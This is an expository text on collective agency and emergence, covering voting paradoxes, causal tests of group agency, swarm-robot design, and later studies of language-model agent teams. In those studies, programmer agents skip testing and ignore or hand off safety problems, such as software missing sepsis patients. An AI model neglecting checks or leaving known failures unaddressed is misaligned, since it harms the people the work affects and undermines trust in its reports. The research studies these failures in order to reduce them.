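| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

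Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure for linked questions like these can always give complete and consistent results if it allows every consistent combination of votes and treats all voters alike and all questions alike.

The court can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Suppose Judge 3 had instead thought that there was a valid contract but that the defendant had not broken it. Again, only one judge would consider the defendant liable, but the same procedure would clear him. We therefore can't work out the court's view on liability from the judges' views on liability alone.

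We can work out the group's view from all its members' votes and the procedure, so nothing here is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. The paradox shows only that, to keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes adopt one that most of its members reject. This is a reason to attribute the view to the group and not just to a majority of its members.

### When one decision-maker predicts the group

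*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for collective agency that does not depend on what a group's members think. Under this test, a group is a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational decision-maker in place of several, correctly predicts the group's behaviour. The aim is to detect when several AI systems unintentionally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has alone.

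The test requires a translation from a detailed model of the members, their goals and their circumstances into the simpler model. If we change the circumstances in the detailed model, let the members respond and translate the result, we must get the same answer as when we make the corresponding change in the simpler model. This resembles Israeli and Goldenfeld's consistency test for cellular automata, but it also covers the effects of interventions. Since any behaviour is "rational" for someone who is indifferent to every outcome, a non-trivial agent must also change its policy in at least some circumstances.

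Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and the other, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor therefore aims for a high prediction and the critic for an accurate one, but neither aims directly for the reward.

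Suppose action 0 earns a reward 30% of the time and action 1 earns it 80% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 and 0.8, so the actor chooses action 1. If we raise the chance for action 0 to 90%, the critic's prediction changes and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent pursuing the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every combination of probabilities in their one-step model, so the actor and critic together count as one agent whose goal is the reward. This explains why the system has an incentive to influence its surroundings, even though neither component appeared to have one under an earlier method for analysing single agents.

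The result assumes that the critic has learned to predict perfectly. The simpler model also has no critic, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions.

### Fixed rules and voting countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: the members' rules stay the same however their circumstances change, the description of the group preserves every difference in the inputs to its decision, and every change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

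For example, if ants follow a permanently fixed choice rule, their traffic changes with the pheromone, but the relation between pheromone and traffic stays the same even if a branch no longer leads to food. Agents that learn or plan can change this relation, so the theorem does not exclude them. The theorem also does not apply to descriptions that merge different inputs. It therefore only partly answers the question of when particles can form an agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues call for a more complete theory.

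To measure degrees of collective agency, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. A citizen's satisfaction is

a × q − b × q² − d × (world pollution)²

The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers reduced many citizens' liking for pollution (a), as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how the countries' votes changed. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into the preferences of five imaginary decision-makers, one per country, and tested the predictions on 500 new cases.

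The study compared three voting systems. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) system, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total satisfaction. In median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. In the random-dictator system, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline in the table always predicts the result that would occur if preferences did not change.

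| Voting system | Baseline error | Error with one decision-maker per country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% smaller |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% smaller |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% larger |

With VCG voting, a country is exactly equivalent to one agent, because the sum of the citizens' formulas has the same form as each one. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect translation. The result for median voting is more informative, because a median vote isn't guaranteed to behave like one person's choice.

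Countries ruled by random dictators score poorly because the dictator changes at random, even though one citizen is in control each time. If we knew who the dictator was, a model with that citizen's preferences would predict the country's choices exactly. Groups therefore score better on this test when they act like the same agent each time, and a low score can reflect chance as well as conflict between members.

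### Do the members have to intend to act together?

Many philosophers would not accept an actor and a critic as a collective agent, even if modeling them as one decision-maker predicts their behavior well. In Michael Bratman's account of shared agency, each participant intends that they act together, their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Castelfranchi and Conte similarly require, for intentional cooperation, that both agents know they depend on each other and that both want both actions done. The actor and the critic need no such intentions or knowledge.

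List and Pettit require less. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise their view, a group can be an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, even if its members share no beliefs or desires. A court could then be an agent even if its judges disagree, but whether it is one still depends on how it works internally, not only on whether a simple model predicts its behaviour.

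Whether agents with a shared goal pass the behavioural test for a collective agent depends on how they reason about one another. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single decision-maker would always choose 1 for both. But if each agent expects the other to choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so both can keep choosing 0. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose 1 and the pair counts as one agent.

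Shared intentions do not guarantee that a group will behave like a single rational agent. Two people may sincerely intend to carry a sofa upstairs together but stand waiting because each expects the other to lift first. A model that treats them as one rational decision-maker would wrongly predict that the sofa moves.

The two approaches agree more closely if the behavioural test covers unusual circumstances. Someone who intends to carry the sofa together with a friend will probably help if the friend stumbles, while someone who is only trying to clear her own hallway may not. A model could miss this difference if it only has to predict ordinary trips up the stairs, but could detect it if it also has to predict what happens after a stumble. Prediction alone still doesn't establish whether a person who walks away halfway up has broken a commitment to the other, which some accounts of shared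 intention are meant to explain.

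## Can designers get the group behaviour they want?

Designers can often get the group behaviour they want if they restrict either the behaviours they ask for or the rules they consider. No known method works for every kind of group. Agents, including language-model agents, can also fail as a group even when each does its own job properly.

### From wanted behaviour back to rules

We can find out what a rule does by running it, but a designer has to work backwards from the group behaviour she wants to a rule for individual agents that produces it. This is called the inverse problem. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014) say in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* that predicting group behaviour from rules is an open challenge, and that the inverse problem is even less well understood.

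Designers can't try every possible rule because there are too many. In a cellular automaton like the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on nine cells, which have 512 possible arrangements. That allows 2^512 different rules, or about 10^154. If the behaviour is computationally irreducible, designers also have to run each candidate in full.

In *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, Li, Ren and Lu (2026) call the inverse problem "ill-posed". It may have no solution or several, and a small change in the target may require a very different rule. The ants' rule for choosing between two equal bridges illustrates all three difficulties. Suppose a designer gives the same rule to robots choosing between two routes. Any exponent above 1 makes one route dominate, and any exponent below 1 gives an even split. No values of n and k guarantee a steady split of 51 to 49, so to get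 one she has to change the form of the rule, for example by making one route slightly more attractive.

Li and colleagues suggest rating designs by how controllable, reproducible and formally checkable they are. Their proposal is still a research programme, and their pilot simulations did not test its hypotheses.

### Is it contradictory to engineer emergence?

If emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody predicted, then it seems that nobody can engineer it. The contradiction disappears once we separate "unpredicted" from "not written into any part":

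| | Written into a part | Not written into any part |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | Robots drive in a circle by following a timetable | Robots that lay virtual pheromone, with n = 2, settle on one of two routes |
| **Not predicted** | Robots follow a randomly generated timetable, which happens to trace a figure of eight | Two robots block each other in a doorway |

De Wolf and Holvoet's definition of emergence depends on the table's columns, while Ronald and colleagues' test depends largely on its rows, because it requires the observer to be surprised. Designers who want emergence aim for the top right cell, which meets De Wolf and Holvoet's definition but usually fails Ronald and colleagues' test. Bedau's weak emergence is also compatible with design, because a designer can simulate a rule many times before installing it.

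### Compiling a building plan into traffic rules

Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal's robots build structures out of square foam bricks. They can climb only one brick at a time and cannot squeeze a brick between two others. They do not send one another plans or instructions. Instead, as the team explains in an account published by O'Reilly, they coordinate by stigmergy, through the structure itself. The method has four steps:

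1. A user specifies the finished structure, and a program called a compiler turns it into a flat map that gives the final height of the stack at each site.
2. The compiler adds one-way arrows between neighbouring sites, so that robots can reach every site and leave again. It backtracks whenever the arrows form a loop or cut off a site.
3. If no set of arrows works, the compiler reports that the robots cannot build the structure from the chosen starting brick.
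4. Otherwise, every robot receives the same map and the same program. It fetches a brick, follows the arrows, and adds the brick at a site where the local conditions allow it.

A robot may add a brick to an unfinished stack if two conditions hold. Every stack with an arrow leading to it must be taller or already finished. Every stack its own arrows lead to must be equally high, unless the plan calls for a step between the two that is too high to climb.

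For example, suppose the plan is a row of three stacks with heights of 1, 2 and 1, and the first brick is in place. The first robot is allowed to put a brick at the second site because the first stack is taller and the third site is also empty. The next robot is not allowed to raise the second stack, because the third site is now lower, so it puts its brick there. The second and third stacks are then level, so a third robot can add the last brick to the second. If the second stack had reached its full height before the third site had a brick, it would have left a drop of two bricks, which no robot can descend.

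Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will complete the structure. The main danger is that every unfinished site might be waiting for another one. This can't happen because the map contains no loops, so any chain of waiting sites must end at a site where a robot can build.

The proof covers the robots' rules but not their hardware. In a test, one robot built a small staircase ten times within four hours, taking about 20 minutes each time. People corrected minor errors by hand and had to reset the robot six times, once because dust had settled on a sensor and once because it had fallen off.

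The finished building is not emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, because every robot carries a map of it. No robot contains the order in which the bricks are laid, which differs from run to run. In another of the team's programs, the robots have no map. They extend straight paths of bricks and start side branches with a fixed probability. The resulting network is emergent by the same definition, but the user controls only its general style, not its exact layout.

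### Predicting averages with rate equations

For many swarms, the designer cares about an average, such as how many objects the robots collect per hour. *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems*, by Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan, explains how to calculate such averages from one robot's program. We list the states a robot can be in, such as searching or avoiding a collision, and use one variable for the average number of robots in each. Each transition between states lowers one of these averages and raises another. The transition rates come from geometry, from tests with one or two robots, or from fitting the model to data.

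In *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg model robots that search an arena for small pucks and carry them home. Once all the pucks are home, robots only search or avoid one another. The equation for the average number of searching robots, N, then reduces to

dN/dt = −αN(N + N₀) + (N₀ − N)/τ

N₀ is the total number of robots, α is the rate at which a robot detects another one, and τ is how long an avoiding manoeuvre takes. The first term is the rate at which robots stop searching after meeting another robot. Meetings between two searching robots count twice, because both turn away. The second term is the rate at which robots finish avoiding and search again. N stops changing when the two terms cancel.

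With the published values of α = 0.04 and τ = 3 seconds, we can solve this for different group sizes. The model also assumes that interference lengthens each trip home, which would take 16 seconds without other robots:

| Robots | Searching, on average | Share searching | Length of a trip home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 52% | 35 seconds |
| 10 | 3.8 | 38% | 54 seconds |
| 20 | 5.0 | 25% | 93 seconds |

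Four times as many robots therefore provide less than twice as many searchers, and each delivery takes much longer. In the full equations, a certain group size collects all the pucks in the shortest time. This best size is smaller when avoiding manoeuvres take longer. Detailed simulations of small groups agreed well with these predictions.

Designers can use the same approach to set a robot's parameters. Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues (2001), in *A macroscopic analytical model of collaboration in distributed robotic systems*, studied robots that pull sticks out of holes. Each stick takes two robots, so a robot that finds one grips it and waits for help. If robots let go immediately, help will hardly ever arrive in time. If eight robots wait indefinitely in an arena with 16 sticks, each may end up holding a different stick, leaving none free to help. The best waiting time is between these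 extremes, and calculating it takes no more work when there are more robots.

This method treats robots much as physicists treat spins in a mean-field magnet. The rate at which the group pulls out sticks, like the magnetisation, is nominally emergent, but it isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense if the equations predict it. The equations work best for robots that don't remember the past and are spread evenly over the arena. They are less reliable when robots crowd together, and they predict the average of many runs, so a single run with a small swarm may differ from the prediction.

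### Searching for rules automatically

A designer can also have a computer search for the rule. *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, by Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues, describes automatic off-line design, in which a person specifies a mission and an optimisation program uses simulations to generate the robots' software.

The paper *AutoMoDe* introduced a method of the same name and applies this to e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots. The designer defines a score for the whole swarm, such as how many robots end up in one place. A program then combines ready-made behaviours, such as stopping or moving towards other robots, with conditions for switching between them, such as being on a black floor. It tests many combinations in simulation and keeps the one with the best score. All the robots run that combination, which people can read and understand.

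The first version, called Vanilla, worked well on two tasks, gathering in one place and foraging, and its results largely carried over from simulation to real robots. On five new tasks, it outperformed EvoStick, a method that evolves a neural network, but not human experts. Its designers blamed the search algorithm, and a later version with a better one outperformed the experts. *An experiment in automatic design of robot swarms* reports that swarms designed by people also do worse in reality than in simulation. Both people and programs did better with fewer options, probably because a small set of behaviours leaves less room for solutions that exploit quirks of the simulator.

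This approach suits weak emergence because it requires only simulations, not a theory of how the rule produces the result. No robot has to represent the group's behaviour either. The AgentLink group's test is as hard to apply here as it was with the evolved rubbish-collecting robot.

Slezak and Hagh (2026), in *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures*, use a more guided search. Their simulated builders, modelled on tent caterpillars, stretch lines of silk between branches. In one task, the silk should cover a set share of the area. The expected gain per step is the chance that a new line covers fresh area times the area it then adds. For example, if a fifth of the lines add 0.5% each and the rest add nothing, the average gain is 0.1%.

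The builders first acted at random, which showed what was possible without design. Coverage levelled off at about 85%, even when builders could see the whole area, because more and more of their lines crossed existing silk. The next step is to change the rule to raise one of the two factors. For example, a builder can estimate how much silk is nearby and move on if there is enough.

Slezak and Hagh count a design as successful only if the average over many runs is close to the target and the runs differ little. Without the second condition, a design with a target of 60% would succeed if half its runs covered 40% and the other half 80%, even though no run came close to the target.

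### Agents that repair their own cooperation

The theory of adaptive multi-agent systems comes from the team at IRIT in Toulouse whose definition of emergence rules out any knowledge of the system's function in the code. The designer therefore cannot give the agents a score for the whole system. Instead, each agent looks for "non-cooperative situations" and tries to remove them. There are three main kinds:

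- the agent receives a signal that it can't interpret, or that it can interpret in several ways;
- it understands the signal but can't do anything with it;
- it acts in a way that is useless or harmful to others.

An agent can respond by adjusting its own parameters, changing which agents it works with, creating new agents or removing itself. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each detects the conflict, and the one with the less urgent delivery backs up. Neither robot needs information about how many parcels the group should deliver.

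The theory's central claim, the functional adequacy theorem, is that for any system that performs adequately in its environment, there is a system whose parts all cooperate and that performs equally well there. If this is true, designers can consider only cooperative systems without sacrificing performance.

However, the theorem proves only that such a system exists, not how to build it. Mathematicians have likewise proved that the first player can always win the board game Hex, but the proof does not give the winning moves. The theorem also assumes that cooperative activity never makes a system inadequate, which is doubtful when agents judge cooperation locally. If both robots in the corridor back up to let the other pass, then both advance and meet again, they can repeat this forever.

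A defender could reply that the designer should add this case to the list of non-cooperative situations. But the designer would then be extending the list after each failure, and the theory has no test for when the list is complete. If every failure counts as a lack of cooperation, the theorem becomes true by definition. The theory is therefore more useful to designers as a checklist than as a guarantee.

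### When every agent meets its specification and the group does not

Designers also have to avoid group behaviour they do not want. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergence with such failures in mind. Let F be a test that is true if a behaviour meets the specification and false otherwise. If πᵢ is the policy of agent i, and π is what all N agents do together, a property is emergent if

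F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula covers two opposite cases. In one, every agent passes the test alone but the group fails. In the other, the group passes although some agents fail alone, as when two robots together pull out a stick that neither can pull out alone.

Altmann and colleagues address the first case. They argue that designers can rarely give agents the true specification for the whole group and instead give each agent a local approximation of it. Unwanted emergence occurs when the agents satisfy all the local specifications but the group violates the true one.

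They demonstrate this with two agents in each of two gridworlds, simple environments made of square cells. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching a target. Some agents plan their routes and others learn them, but none takes the other agent into account.

In the first gridworld, the agents collect coins along a quarter circle. One agent starts at equal distances from the coins at the two ends. If it heads for the end near the other agent, the other agent gets there first, and it then trails behind from coin to coin without ever collecting one. In the second gridworld, two agents start in different rooms, and each has to reach a target in the other's room. They are equally far from the only door, so they arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

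Altmann and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the agents' local specifications:

| Problem | Change for planning agents | Change for learning agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Steps cost slightly less towards one end of the arc | A coin counts as further away if the other agent is in the way | At least four fewer steps, on average |
| Blocking | Steps cost different amounts in different places | An extra target sends one agent on a short detour | Both reach their targets, in 16.8 steps on average (planning) or 13 (learning) |

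The changes made to address chasing also helped when coins were placed randomly, where the problem had appeared in 15 of 20 arrangements. The solution to blocking is less reliable. The planning agents' step costs suit one layout, so the agents could meet at the door again if they started elsewhere. The learning agents' training succeeded in only six of ten attempts.

Altmann and colleagues assign such failures to Fromm's type III because they consider them unpredictable, but anyone can predict the blockage by counting the steps to the door. Their definition requires a specification, not unpredictability, so it can't apply to ants or magnets, for which nobody has written one.

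### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Language-model agents can fail in a similar way when they divide up a task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The study tested five models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

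In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The other task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, with many views but almost no misinformation.

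The researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard for safety. The table shows how far the teams fell below it, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing a single agent does not show how a team of the same agents will behave.

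Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for when bystanders each leave it to others to help. Programmers in a team were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else.

To check this explanation, the researchers compared runs in which agents had tested, noticed and tried to fix problems equally often. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after this adjustment. The evidence is correlational. Another Claude model labelled the behaviour after being told how each run had turned out, though it had to support its labels with quotes from the transcripts. For the recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part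 of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The researchers then tried several changes to the teams:

- **A safety lead and a safety document.** One programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This combination was the most reliable. It brought teams close to single agents in nearly every case, although a gap of 8 points remained for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.
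- **A safety lead alone.** This often helped with sepsis, but less consistently with the recommender.
- **The document alone.** It helped somewhat, apparently by making agents more cautious, since they didn't test the software more often.
- **Reviews and group chat.** Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models with sepsis.

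In a third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's.

These failures fit Altmann and colleagues' definition fairly well, because each programmer can complete its own module while the system misses patients. However, the two stated goals could not both be met, so even a single agent violated the full specification. A team that caught fewer cases may also have stayed closer to the budget. The experiment shows that teams make a different trade-off from single agents, and that nobody chose this trade-off for them.

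### One agent for each user

The programmers in those teams at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share a limited resource. They compared one agent that serves everyone, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. For the two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the results in three of the four environments were:

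| Shared resource | What the score measures | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team that can communicate (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of code added before the deadline, compared with the best possible plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

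In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a special request. Coordinators fulfilled it about twice as often as teams did.

The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, an agent often had all the facts about an urgent patient but didn't book an appointment. Among the personal assistants, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for that agent to read it before ordering.

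More communication did not always help. Opus 5 agents at the clinic succeeded in 81% of cases when they communicated only through shared patient notes, and in 70% when they could message one another.

The remedies differed because the causes did. On the computing budget task, adding a leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first raised scores, and teams of four or eight then did better than the coordinator. Letting only a leader place the order barely helped the personal assistants, which needed a technical block that stopped an agent from ordering while it had unread messages. When failed episodes with Opus 5 were rerun with this block, 73% fulfilled the request, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged.

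At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The main instruction was to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments. So separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a coordinator, although this comparison doesn't show whether the coordinator would have improved as much with the same instructions. By contrast, Riedl's prompts in the number-guessing game changed how agents coordinated without clearly raising their success rate.

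Paliskara and colleagues measured success for the group as a whole, but each user had asked only for their own jobs to be done, their own code to be added or their own appointment to be booked. An agent can therefore serve its user well and still lower the group's score. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who sets the group's specification. A company can set one for its own agents and appoint a leader to enforce it. When agents belonging to strangers use the same booking site, there may be nobody with the authority to do either.
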